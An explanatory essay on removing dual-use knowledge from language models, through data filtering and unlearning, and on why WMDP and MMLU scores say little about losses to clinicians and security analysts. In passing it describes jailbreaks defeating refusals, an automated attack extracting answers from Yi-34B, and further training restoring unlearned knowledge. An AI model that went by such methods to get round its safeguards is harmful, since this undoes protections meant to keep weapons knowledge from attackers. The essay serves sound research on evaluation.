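# Why multiple-choice hazard benchmarks say little about what professionals lose when dual-use knowledge is removed from AI models

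## How dual-use knowledge is removed and how the result is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include virology papers, chemistry textbooks and write-ups of software exploits. From these they pick up a lot of dual-use knowledge, which is useful both for protective or scientific work and for making weapons or carrying out attacks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusals. Some developers and researchers have therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself from the model.

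Developers remove dual-use knowledge in two main ways. Pretraining data filtering leaves documents on a topic out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge it had. With either method, the developer must then show that the dangerous knowledge is gone and the rest remains, usually with two multiple-choice scores. The hazard score, which should fall, is accuracy on a test of hazardous or near-hazardous knowledge. The retention check, which should hold steady, is accuracy on a test of knowledge the model should keep. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave this pairing its common form in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which defines success as lower accuracy on its own test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), with performance maintained on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects.

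Clinicians, biosafety officers and malware analysts work with material very close to what developers want to remove from models. How much anyone can infer about these professionals' losses from a steady MMLU score depends on how the removal works and which questions MMLU and the hazard benchmark contain.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering happens before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, filtered out material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A classifier, which was a small language model, gave every document a harmfulness score. The researchers dropped every document that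 scored above a chosen threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They also trained a matching model on unfiltered text, and drew the filtered collection from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Any difference between the two models' scores therefore comes from the filter or from noise.

A lower filtering threshold removes more weapons material but also more of the ordinary science that legitimate users need. Chen and colleagues found that most of the performance lost to an overly aggressive filter was on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Some documents help both legitimate and malicious users, and the researchers say it is still an open question how precisely a filter can target the harmful part.

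The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some, using its answers to WMDP questions as harmful text and its answers to MMLU's chemistry and biology questions as harmless text. On this material the best classifier reached an F1 score (a joint measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96. But when they added it to the small classifier as a second step in real pretraining, the hazard score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They chose the small classifier alone after comparing how each filter traded WMDP accuracy against MMLU science accuracy. Because they used the same two benchmarks to help choose the filter and then to score it, a good pair of scores is less surprising.

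Other filters are cruder or finer than this one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained open models on filtered text. One of their filters was a blocklist, which flags any document containing listed terms. It removed about 10% of the training data, according to a summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the research group behind the study. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents a finer method, which filters tokens, the words and word-pieces that a model processes, instead of whole documents.

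### Unlearning

Filtering requires pretraining a new model, which is expensive. Unlearning instead trains a finished model a little further on two collections of text, a forget set with content the developer wants to remove and a retain set with content the developer wants to keep. The training objective treats the two sets differently.

Li and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), along with their benchmark. Text passes through a language model in layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. Later layers depend on the activations that earlier ones hand on. RMU spoils those numbers for hazardous text and holds them still for benign text. Write h_new(t) for the activations of token t in the model under change, and h_old(t) for the activations of the same token in a frozen copy of the original.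 The objective, or loss, has two parts:

- L_forget = the average over forget-set tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²
- L_retain = the average over retain-set tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

The vector u is a random direction, fixed at the start, and c sets how far to push activations in that direction. Training lowers L = L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the weight on L_retain. L_forget drives the activations for hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot process well. L_retain penalises any change in the activations for benign text. The researchers compute the loss at a single layer and adjust only that layer and the two before it. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, this cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by one percentage point.

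The forget set and the retain set determine where hazardous knowledge ends, and the forget set is more specialized. For biology, it consists of the research papers that the question writers used for WMDP. For cybersecurity, the researchers collected passages from GitHub by keyword search, had a language model rate each one from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail, and kept those rated 9 or above. They also built matching retain sets of general biology and ordinary computer science, but they used Wikitext instead, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, because RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set. With similar sets, the model tended to relearn what it had just lost. The retain term therefore directly protects encyclopedia prose, and it protects adjacent knowledge, which is close in content to the removed material but not itself a target, only as far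 as that protection carries over.

Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

Unlearning also may not fully remove the knowledge. When the researchers trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP score recovered, and they concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". This weakness is a major reason to filter training data instead. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* says that interventions on an already-trained model leave the unwanted capabilities in the base model, where jailbreaks or further training can bring them out.

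### The two tests

More than fifty people contributed to WMDP. They came from the Center for AI Safety (a San Francisco non-profit), the biosecurity group SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and many universities. The benchmark cost over $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The version that Li and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2024 has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. An earlier version of the paper reports 4,157 questions and uses the name CUT for the unlearning method, so figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

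The question writers started from threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, these steps run from planning an attack, through repeated design, building and testing of an agent, to its release, with an emphasis on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Topics include the history of bioweapons, research on enhanced pathogens, methods for reconstructing viruses, and viral vectors, which are also used in gene therapy. In cybersecurity, the stages are reconnaissance, weaponisation, exploitation and post-exploitation. Weaponisation and vulnerability discovery account for more than 1,200 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, while reconnaissance accounts for 20. Many of those 1,200 are about reading code or dissecting network packets, which defenders also do. The chemistry questions follow a weapon from buying the ingredients through synthesis and purification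 to transport and use.

A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, and the design of WMDP follows from that. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels:

- Green is basic knowledge to preserve, such as what mitochondria do or that ransomware is a type of malware.
- Yellow is expert material close to the dangerous kind, such as advanced virology or reverse engineering, the skill of working out how a program functions from its compiled form.
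- Red is the hazard proper, such as instructions for a bioweapon or the means to attack a power grid.

All of WMDP's questions are in the yellow category. They cover precursors, neighbours or components of red knowledge, on the theory that a model without the yellow knowledge will also lack the red. WMDP focuses on offensive knowledge, since removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols could harm benevolent users. Reviewers removed any questions they judged sensitive, and 122 of the discarded biology questions were kept as a private check. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on those was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This gives the theory some support, but only from one small model. Because all the questions are yellow, a developer who uses WMDP as directed is trying to remove knowledge that experts in lawful jobs use much of the time.

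Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote the WMDP paper, and colleagues published MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020 to measure how much language models know in general. It has about 14,000 four-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from law and philosophy to physics. Many of the questions come from practice material for school, university and professional exams. Only a minority of the subjects relate to biology, medicine or computer security.

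| Field | MMLU subjects, with number of test questions |
|---|---|
| Biology | High school biology (310), virology (166), college biology (144), anatomy (135), medical genetics (100) |
| Medicine and health | Nutrition (306), professional medicine (272), clinical knowledge (265), human aging (223), college medicine (173) |
| Computer security | Computer security (100) |

Researchers use different parts of MMLU to check what a model retains. Li and colleagues reported the overall score and, separately, the scores for college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. Chen and colleagues used the whole test and, separately, its chemistry and biology questions. Li and colleagues also ran MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies in short conversations, and Chen and colleagues measured how well their models predicted ordinary prose and computer code.

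### From four probabilities to a score

On both tests the model usually writes nothing. The evaluator feeds it the question, the four options under the letters A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator looks up the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest as the model's choice. Suppose the four come out as 0.31 for A, 0.28 for B, 0.22 for C and 0.09 for D, with the rest spread over other tokens. If A is correct, the model gets full credit, exactly as it would with 0.97 on A. The reported score is the share of questions on which the right letter came top. (Li and colleagues give the model no worked examples first, while Chen and colleagues give it a few, which is one reason not to compare raw scores across papers.)

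Guessing alone earns 25%, the chance level, so a raw score overstates what a model knows. There is an old correction for this. Assume that the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the others. Its expected accuracy is then p = k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives

k = (p − 0.25)/0.75

In Anthropic's experiment, filtering lowered a medium-sized model's WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of only 2.9 points. After correction, the share of questions answered without guessing falls from 11.6% to 7.7%, a loss of one third. Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction relative to the chance baseline, which is equivalent because the 0.75 cancels when one corrected score is divided by another. Even before filtering, the model could answer only about one WMDP question in nine without guessing, so the experiment removed a modest amount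 of knowledge from a model that had little. Its MMLU scores held steady in that setting, but they may not under a filter strong enough to remove such knowledge from an expert-level model.

The formula does not account for partial knowledge. A model that could always rule out two wrong options, and then guessed between the remaining two, would score 50% on average. The corrected score would imply that it knew a third of the answers, though it knew none of them outright.

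### What developers disclose

Most of the numbers above come from research models. Little is public about the models that clinicians and analysts actually use. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed their silence to competition and worries over copyright.

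OpenAI has been the most specific, at least about its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing CBRN filters from GPT-4o, so an earlier commercial model was filtered this way too. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 90.0% on MMLU, 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 57.6% on HealthBench, which consists of realistic health conversations and is much closer to a clinician's work than MMLU. But the card mainly compares these scores with those of other OpenAI models such as o3 and o4-mini, which differ from gpt-oss in many ways. The high scores show that the filtered model is capable, but finding out whether filtering caused a loss would require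 scores from the same model trained without the filter.

The closest thing to such a comparison is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Wallace and colleagues disclose that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. They compared the model with o4-mini, which had not had the same cut, after training both to stop refusing. The two scored about the same on general and biology benchmarks, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect. This is weak evidence that users lost nothing, because the models also differ in other ways that could mask an effect. And if the cut left biological ability intact, including hazardous ability, it removed too little to show what users would lose from an effective removal.

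OpenAI describes its data filtering for GPT-5 more generally. It says safety classifiers help keep out harmful or sensitive content, and it gives sexual material involving minors as its example.

Anthropic's published figures come from the experimental twins in its August 2025 post, where it makes no claim about the Claude models it sells. In a later post, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A hospital and an anonymous stranger would get the same model. In that post, Anthropic also points to further work in which it confined dual-use knowledge to a removable part of a model's weights, so a developer could in principle serve versions with and without it.

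Researchers still used the pair of scores in 2026. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues reports WMDP's biology score beside an average of four general benchmarks, and EleutherAI summarizes the finding as a lower WMDP score with minimal loss on MMLU. The group's models kept most of their benchmark performance after filtering removed a tenth of their training data, which led the group to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

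## What counts as a loss to legitimate users

Legitimate-capability loss is how much less a model helps lawful users with their tasks than it would have with the dual-use knowledge left in, totaled across those users and tasks. For example, a biosafety officer might get less help with the next risk assessment. EleutherAI instead relies on benchmark scores for its view that filtering does little harm.

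### The definition

Let u stand for a lawful user and t for a task in that user's work. The loss is then

L = Σ w(u,t) · [s₀(u,t) − s₁(u,t)], summed over all users u and tasks t

- s₀(u,t) is the probability that user u succeeds at task t with the unaltered model.
- s₁(u,t) is the same probability with the altered model.
- w(u,t) is the weight of the task, meaning how often it comes up multiplied by how much depends on getting it right. The weights add up to 1, so L is a drop in the average success rate.

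Success here means that the person gets the task right within the time the work allows. A doctor who finds the right answer after the patient has gone home has not succeeded. Both probabilities assume the references and colleagues the user actually has, which might be an on-call specialist in a university hospital but only a search engine in a small clinic. The two models must differ only in the removal. A bracketed term can be negative if users do better with the altered model, for instance because a filter also removed misleading text.

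In a hypothetical example, a model has lost two groups of facts: how long the viral vectors used in gene therapy persist in a patient, and which changes to a virus call for stricter laboratory containment. A hospital doctor and a biosafety officer both use the model. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes they have the same chance of success at any given task.

| Task | Success, unaltered model | Success, altered model | Doctor's weight | Officer's weight |
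|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting precautions for gene-therapy patients | 90% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Reviewing experiments on modified viruses | 80% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Everything else | 90% | 90% | 0.98 | 0.40 |

The doctor loses 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points. The officer loses 0.10 × 20 + 0.50 × 30 = 17 points from the same missing facts. If a thousand such doctors use the model for every such officer, and each person counts equally, the average loss is still only about 0.4 points. A single figure for all users would hide the officer's loss almost completely, so it makes more sense to calculate L separately for each profession.

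The weights are partly a matter of judgement. An employer can count how often a task comes up, but it is harder to judge how much depends on it, and a rare task such as advising after a laboratory accident may deserve a large weight. A benchmark that counts every question equally weights each topic by its number of questions, and there is no reason to expect those weights to match the topic's importance in any particular job.

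### What it is easily confused with

A model that refuses a question may still know the answer. Li and colleagues put a biology question and a cybersecurity question to Yi-34B, an open model. It declined both, but an automated jailbreak got answers out of it in under 50 optimisation steps. After unlearning with an early version of their method, the same attack produced only gibberish, even after 2,500 steps. This demonstration covered only two questions, and further training can still bring unlearned knowledge back. The difference between refusing and not knowing matters to lawful users because a developer can switch off refusals for a verified customer, but doing so won't restore knowledge the model lacks. Multiple-choice scoring can also miss refusals, since the model never has to write a reply.

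Refusals affect the baseline too. If the unaltered model already refuses to answer the officer's question, the officer loses nothing more when the knowledge behind it is removed, and the bracketed term in the formula is zero. To isolate the effect of removal, an evaluator has to give both models the same refusal training, or none.

General damage to a model is also a loss, but it affects all users. Li and colleagues tested an unlearning method called LLMU for comparison. On Zephyr-7B, it cut the MMLU score from 58.5% to 45.2% and the MT-Bench conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00, while WMDP biology fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%. No developer would ship that model, and the retention check does detect the damage. The officer's 17-point loss is harder to detect because the model still does everything else as well as before.

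The fall in the hazard score also does not measure the loss to legitimate users. Hazard depends on what attackers can do, and an attack takes many steps. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high WMDP score may still lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into a weapon. Removing facts from such a model might barely reduce the real danger, but an officer who needed one of those facts would notice immediately. Conversely, some knowledge may help attackers and be of almost no use to anyone in a lawful job.

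Finally, users can recover some losses immediately by giving the model a reference text. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in WMDP's forget set. They tested models on these questions closed-book, without the abstract, and open-book, with it. The filtered models did well open-book. Models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of forget-set text, did badly even when the abstract gave the answer. Two models with similar closed-book scores could therefore leave the same user with very different losses.

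Suppose the officer in the example pastes the relevant pages of a containment manual into the chat, which raises success at reviewing experiments with the altered model from 50% to 75%. If success with the unaltered model stays at 80%, the officer's loss falls from 17 points to 4.5. This case is favourable because the officer already has the right pages. O'Brien and colleagues likewise gave their models an abstract that contained the answer, but someone at work has to know which document to look for, and may have turned to the model to find out.

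Developers can also reduce the loss by giving trusted users access to the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could connect a filtered model to databases of dual-use knowledge for these users only. Li and colleagues propose serving the unaltered model to approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers. Anyone who gets the unaltered model loses nothing, but the developer must first verify who its customers are and what they intend. A clinician who doesn't get through the checks still bears the full loss.

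### What it takes to validate an inference from a score

Psychologists faced the problem of scores standing in for something else long before language models existed. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called traits such as anxiety constructs. Testers assume that a construct is reflected in test performance, but they have no fully adequate way to observe it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

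Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can support one inference but not another. MMLU, for example, may be a good way to rank models by general knowledge but a poor way to estimate what a malware analyst has lost. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, most students who scored high on the engineering scale of a vocational interest test were working as engineers 19 years later, but they thought this gave only weak grounds for trusting the test's other scales. They argued that practitioners should not rely on a test until its proponents have shown that predictions based on it are accurate.

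They distinguished constructs from criteria, the outcomes that a tester wants to predict. A block test may predict something an employer cares about, even if the employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. When knowledge is removed from a model, the construct is the model's knowledge of virology or malware, and the criterion is success at professional work. Estimating L from a benchmark score therefore takes two inferences, from the score to the knowledge and from the knowledge to the work.

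Later theorists disagreed about how much the word "validity" should cover. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that it should include the social consequences of using a score as well as what the score means. On this view, if a developer releases a filtered model because its MMLU score held steady, the effects on biosafety officers are part of the case for or against using the score that way. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objected that support for a score's meaning and support for its use are different concerns, and that using one word for both has held the field back. Cizek's distinction is useful here because how much professionals lose is a question about meaning, which can be answered without deciding whether the removal was worthwhile.

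*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and about 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures describe the field and do not show that WMDP or MMLU is invalid, but they do mean that nobody should simply assume that a benchmark reflects real work. The paper also recommends measuring the parts of a composite ability separately. This recommendation applies directly to MMLU, which averages scores across 57 subjects.

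Another recent paper, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), takes up two classic requirements. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and those correlations should also set them apart from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest statistical model for this treats each score as a mixture:

score on test j = λⱼ·g + dⱼ

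Here g is an ability that several tests share, λⱼ is how strongly test j depends on it, and dⱼ is whatever is particular to test j, including noise. Ordinary models differ widely in g because better-trained models tend to do better at nearly everything, so MMLU could correlate strongly with, say, a test of outbreak investigation. But removal is designed to change dⱼ for a few subjects without changing g, so a correlation among unaltered models is weak evidence about an altered one. Cronbach and Meehl listed stability under experimental intervention among the kinds of evidence relevant to validity, and removing knowledge is such an intervention.

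### The argument from steady scores to small losses

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends setting out the claims based on a score as an explicit argument, with every inference and assumption stated, and then judging whether the argument is complete and each step plausible. For the pair of scores that developers report, the argument runs as follows:

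1. A lower hazard score shows that the removal took out hazardous knowledge and not the knowledge defenders use.
2. A steady general score means that no part of the model's knowledge suffered a sizeable loss.
3. Adjacent knowledge is still whole.
4. Picking the right answer from a list measures knowledge as the model would use it in free answers.
5. Knowledge measured in this way predicts success at professional work.

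Therefore professionals lose little.

The first three premises are about how the removal changed the model's knowledge, and the last two apply the result to people at work. Premise 3 needs separate support because a general test may contain hardly any questions on the adjacent material. Premise 4 resembles a case Cronbach and Meehl mention, in which a multiple-choice spelling test replaces dictation. The replacement may be reasonable, but to find out, someone has to give both tests to the same pupils and compare the results.

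If a premise fails, the scores are no longer evidence that professionals lose little. The loss could still be small, and a study of users working with both models could find that it is.

Neither of the two main research groups fully draws this conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues report no observed degradation to "unrelated capabilities", which is a much narrower claim, since a virologist's or biosafety officer's knowledge is closely related to what the group's filter removes. Their checks fit the narrower claim. One used MMLU without its biology subjects, and another used only high-school and college biology because virology and medical genetics overlapped too much with WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much data may affect a model "in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks".

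In their post announcing WMDP, Li and colleagues say their experiments show that a developer can remove hazardous knowledge without affecting general knowledge in other domains, such as general biology. Their evidence is a nearly unchanged MMLU score, so the claim relies on premise 2. But the same post recommends giving security professionals and virology researchers the unaltered model, which would be pointless if they had little to lose. The paper says that unlearning dual-use knowledge "may harm defenders as much as attackers", especially in cybersecurity. The early version of their method pushed the model towards a novice's level on a list of topics that included malware analysis.

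Li and colleagues are more optimistic about biology. They think some knowledge is mainly offensive and could be removed without much harm to defensive work. This is the closest they come to the full conclusion, but they support it only with an example, the history of bioweapons programmes, and don't measure defensive work. It also covers only part of what they test. In the earlier version of WMDP, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions are about viral vectors, whose medical benefits they call significant.

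## What a fall in the hazard score shows

According to Premise 1 of the argument, a lower hazard score shows that a model has lost hazardous knowledge and kept the knowledge defenders use. Published tests give some support to the first claim, at least in biology. The score can't support the second because it doesn't show who used the lost facts.

WMDP awards one point for each right answer. Suppose that removal makes a model forget some of the facts behind the N questions. Let rᵢ be 1 if the model forgot fact i and 0 if it didn't. Let aᵢ be the fact's value to an attacker and dᵢ its value to a defender. Then:

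- Fall in the share of questions the model knows = (1/N) · Σ rᵢ
- Help denied to attackers = Σ aᵢ·rᵢ
- Help denied to defenders = Σ dᵢ·rᵢ

The first line contains neither aᵢ nor dᵢ, so the score falls by the same amount whether a developer deletes a hundred facts that only a weapon maker would want or a hundred that virologists use every week. Li and colleagues define a lower score as the goal, so by their measure both deletions succeed equally. The third line also understates what defenders lose, because it leaves out any untested facts that were deleted at the same time.

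### Two models at chance level

In a hypothetical case, a model knows 20,000 facts about viruses, and WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the test, asks about 1,273 of them, one per question. The real questions also cover some subjects outside virology. One developer removes only the 1,273 tested facts, and another removes all 20,000.

| | Narrow removal | Broad removal |
|---|---|---|
| Virus facts the model still knows | 18,727 | 0 |
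| Expected WMDP-Bio score | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that it knows a virus fact picked at random | 94% | 0% |

Both models now guess at every question. With 1,273 questions, a guessing model will usually score between about 22.6% and 27.4%, so the narrowly altered model could score slightly above or below the other by chance. A biosafety officer using both models would notice the real difference between them within a few questions.

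Real removals bring scores close to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU left Zephyr-7B at 31.2% on WMDP-Bio, which is 8% after correction for guessing, down from 52%. If a stronger setting then destroyed the rest of the model's virology knowledge, the score could drop only about six more points before reaching chance. A developer who keeps lowering the score therefore learns less and less from it, just when the removal may be spreading to knowledge that nobody meant to remove.

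The hazard score alone cannot show that the removal was broad, but defenders of the usual pair of scores can fairly reply that the retention check is meant to catch this. Whether it does depends on how much virology it contains, which premises 2 and 3 cover.

A score near chance also doesn't show why the model gets the questions wrong. A model that always chose A would score about 25% if the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick the right answers to half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, then tested it on the other half. At every layer it did only slightly better than guessing. This is decent evidence that the unlearned models didn't hold the answers in an easily readable form,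 although further training did bring cybersecurity answers back.

Other researchers use the test more loosely. *ICCU* (2026) proposes a form of unlearning through refusal rules in the model's context, and describes WMDP as measuring whether a model can be stopped from disclosing dangerous information. On that reading, a model passes if it knows the answer but withholds it.

### What the biology questions ask

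Li and colleagues tried to limit what defenders would lose by focusing on offensive knowledge. When some of a weapon's components are dual-use, they wrote questions about the components that are mainly offensive. A developer who targets only this material has some reason to hope that defensive knowledge will survive.

But leaving biosafety protocols off the test doesn't stop the model from losing them. The test contains few questions on them, so the hazard score would be much the same whether or not the model still knew them.

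The questions also overlap with lawful work. To show the test's format, Li and colleagues printed a harmless sample question about which mutation often arises in the poliovirus IRES when the virus adapts to growing in cell culture. The IRES is a stretch of the virus's genetic material that helps a cell start making viral proteins. Anyone who grows poliovirus in a laboratory, including people who make or check polio vaccines, has reason to care about such mutations. When a model can no longer answer questions like this, its hazard score improves even though the model has become less useful to these people.

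Viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genes into cells, are a larger case. Li and colleagues included them despite their medical benefits because they believe that widespread public access to the information would bring little value and could do harm. That may be right about the general public, but a hospital doctor or a biosafety officer may need the information for work involving gene-therapy patients. Viral vectors account for 23% of the biology questions in the earlier version of the benchmark, so a model could lose a good deal of knowledge about gene therapy and its developer could report the lower score as progress.

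Other parts of WMDP have the same mixture. Some biology questions are about assays, the laboratory tests that measure a virus's characteristics, and researchers need assays to study a virus for any purpose. A miscellaneous category of chemistry questions includes how people are likely to respond to a chemical attack and limit the damage, which an emergency planner would consider defensive knowledge.

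Li and colleagues also say that their questions on reconstructing viruses and obtaining pathogens mostly cover information a low-skilled person could find through routine online searches. Defenders and attackers can both look up such a fact if a model no longer supplies it, so a fall in the hazard score on these questions reflects a smaller loss for defenders but also a smaller obstacle for attackers.

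### Can some knowledge go without harm to defence?

Li and colleagues use the history of bioweapons programmes as their example of knowledge that a developer could remove without much harm to defensive work, such as developing vaccines and drugs.

There is a good case for this. A team designing a vaccine needs to know which proteins sit on the pathogen's surface, how it gets into cells and how the immune system responds, but not which government tried to turn the pathogen into a weapon, or at which site. Few clinicians need that history at work, so it would count for little in a calculation of their losses. Those who do need it can usually find it in books. An attacker, however, could save a lot of effort by knowing which methods earlier programmes tried.

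The best counterexample comes from public-health preparedness. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Some victims fell ill weeks after the release. A health department planning for an anthrax attack has to consider that delay when deciding how long exposed people should keep taking antibiotics. Large outbreaks of inhaled anthrax are very rare, so this part of a weapons programme's history is also some of the little medical evidence that planners have from human cases.

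This narrows the claim without refuting it. A developer might be able to remove accounts of how programmes produced and spread their agents and keep the medical findings. But the filter or forget set would have to separate the two, often within a single document, and Chen and colleagues called the precision of such filtering an open question.

The experiments by Li and colleagues don't test the claim either, because they never removed the history alone. Their biology forget set draws on the papers behind all the WMDP-Bio questions, and in the earlier version at least two thirds of those questions belong to other categories, such as dual-use virology and research on enhanced pathogens. Even if a model could lose the history without harm, a fall in the overall biology score wouldn't show that it had lost the history rather than something else.

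### The 122 withheld questions

The strongest evidence for the first half of premise 1 is the check on 122 withheld biology questions. In the earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues ran this check on Zephyr-7B and the much larger Yi-34B, and again found similar accuracy on withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning.

With only 122 questions, the margin of error on each private score is about eight percentage points either way. That could hide a moderate difference between the two sets. It could not hide a failure of unlearning to reach the private questions, because the public biology score fell by 36 points on Zephyr-7B and 45 on Yi-34B. So the check makes it plausible that a model which loses WMDP's material also loses more dangerous material nearby. That is what a proxy for hazard should do. (The same project produced both sets of questions, so the result may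 not carry over to hazards its experts didn't think of.)

The check doesn't measure what professionals lose, because all 122 questions test hazardous knowledge. In the invented case, suppose the private questions ask about 122 of the 18,727 virus facts outside the public test. The narrowly altered model still answers all 122 correctly, so it rightly fails the check, since it is still dangerous. The broadly altered model answers none correctly, so it passes, even though it has become useless to virologists.

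To show in the same way that unlearning spared the knowledge professionals need, Li and colleagues would have needed a second withheld set of questions, on subjects such as diagnosis and laboratory containment, and a steady score on it after unlearning. In test theory, agreement between the public and private hazard questions is convergent evidence. The study lacks discriminant evidence, which would show that unlearning lowers scores only on hazardous knowledge.

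### Whether the forget texts contain the answers

If unlearning deleted only what is in the forget set, one could read the forget set to find out what a model had lost when its score fell. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked to what extent the forget texts contain the answers to the questions. They took the words of seven or more characters from each correct answer, left out common words, and searched the matching forget texts for the rest. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology answers and 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers.

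The high figure for biology is unsurprising, because the forget set consists of the papers that the question writers used. For cybersecurity, Hu and colleagues looked more closely at five of the matches, and four were coincidences. For example, one question was about why a Windows system might have stored only one of two possible scrambled forms of a user's password. The answer is that the password contained a special character. The question was matched to a document about graphics memory on Android phones because the document contained the word "specially". In the remaining match, the text taught something that would help with the question, but it gave a similar command rather than the answer.

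From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the forget texts contain the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate is shaky because one genuine match among five inspected is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, which would put the share of questions between almost none and a third. Keyword matching can also miss real overlap, since an answer made up of short codes, like those in the poliovirus question, has no word long enough to search for. They didn't report a similar inspection of the biology matches, so the 92.9% may include coincidences too.

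Taken at face value, though, the estimate has a striking consequence. If the forget texts taught 15% of the answers, and the model knew all of those and then had to guess, its score would fall by 0.15 × 75, or about 11 points. In the earlier version of the WMDP paper, unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score by 18 points, from 42.9% to 24.9%. At least seven of those points would then have come from questions that the forget texts never taught. (The two papers used different editions of the question set, so this is only a rough comparison. If the true share were a third, the forget texts could account for the whole fall.)

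Hu and colleagues think methods such as RMU get their large reductions by disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole domain. Their own method, SHRED, lowers the probability of the most informative words in the forget texts and tries to leave everything else unchanged. It cut the cybersecurity score by only about three to five points, which gives them a motive to blame the benchmark, and they do treat WMDP as outside SHRED's intended scope. But their general point doesn't depend on SHRED. A larger fall can come from removing the targeted knowledge or from disrupting the model more broadly, and the score is the same in both cases.

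Li and colleagues could answer that the spread is deliberate. They wanted a method that could unlearn a whole field of hazardous knowledge from a limited sample of texts, so they didn't give it the test questions. If unlearning worked only on facts in the forget set, an attacker could ask about closely related facts instead. This is a sound reason to want unlearning to generalise, but a defender may need those related facts too, so a fall in the hazard score can't reassure them.

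### How closely WMDP follows general ability

A low score may also have nothing to do with removal. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how far safety benchmarks measure general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including MMLU, into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

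WMDP scores were reversed so that a higher number meant a safer model. Their correlations with capability were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity, which means that more capable models tended to get more WMDP questions right. These correlations are stronger than those among the ability tests themselves, which averaged 0.675. Across ordinary models, WMDP accuracy therefore behaves very much like a measure of general ability.

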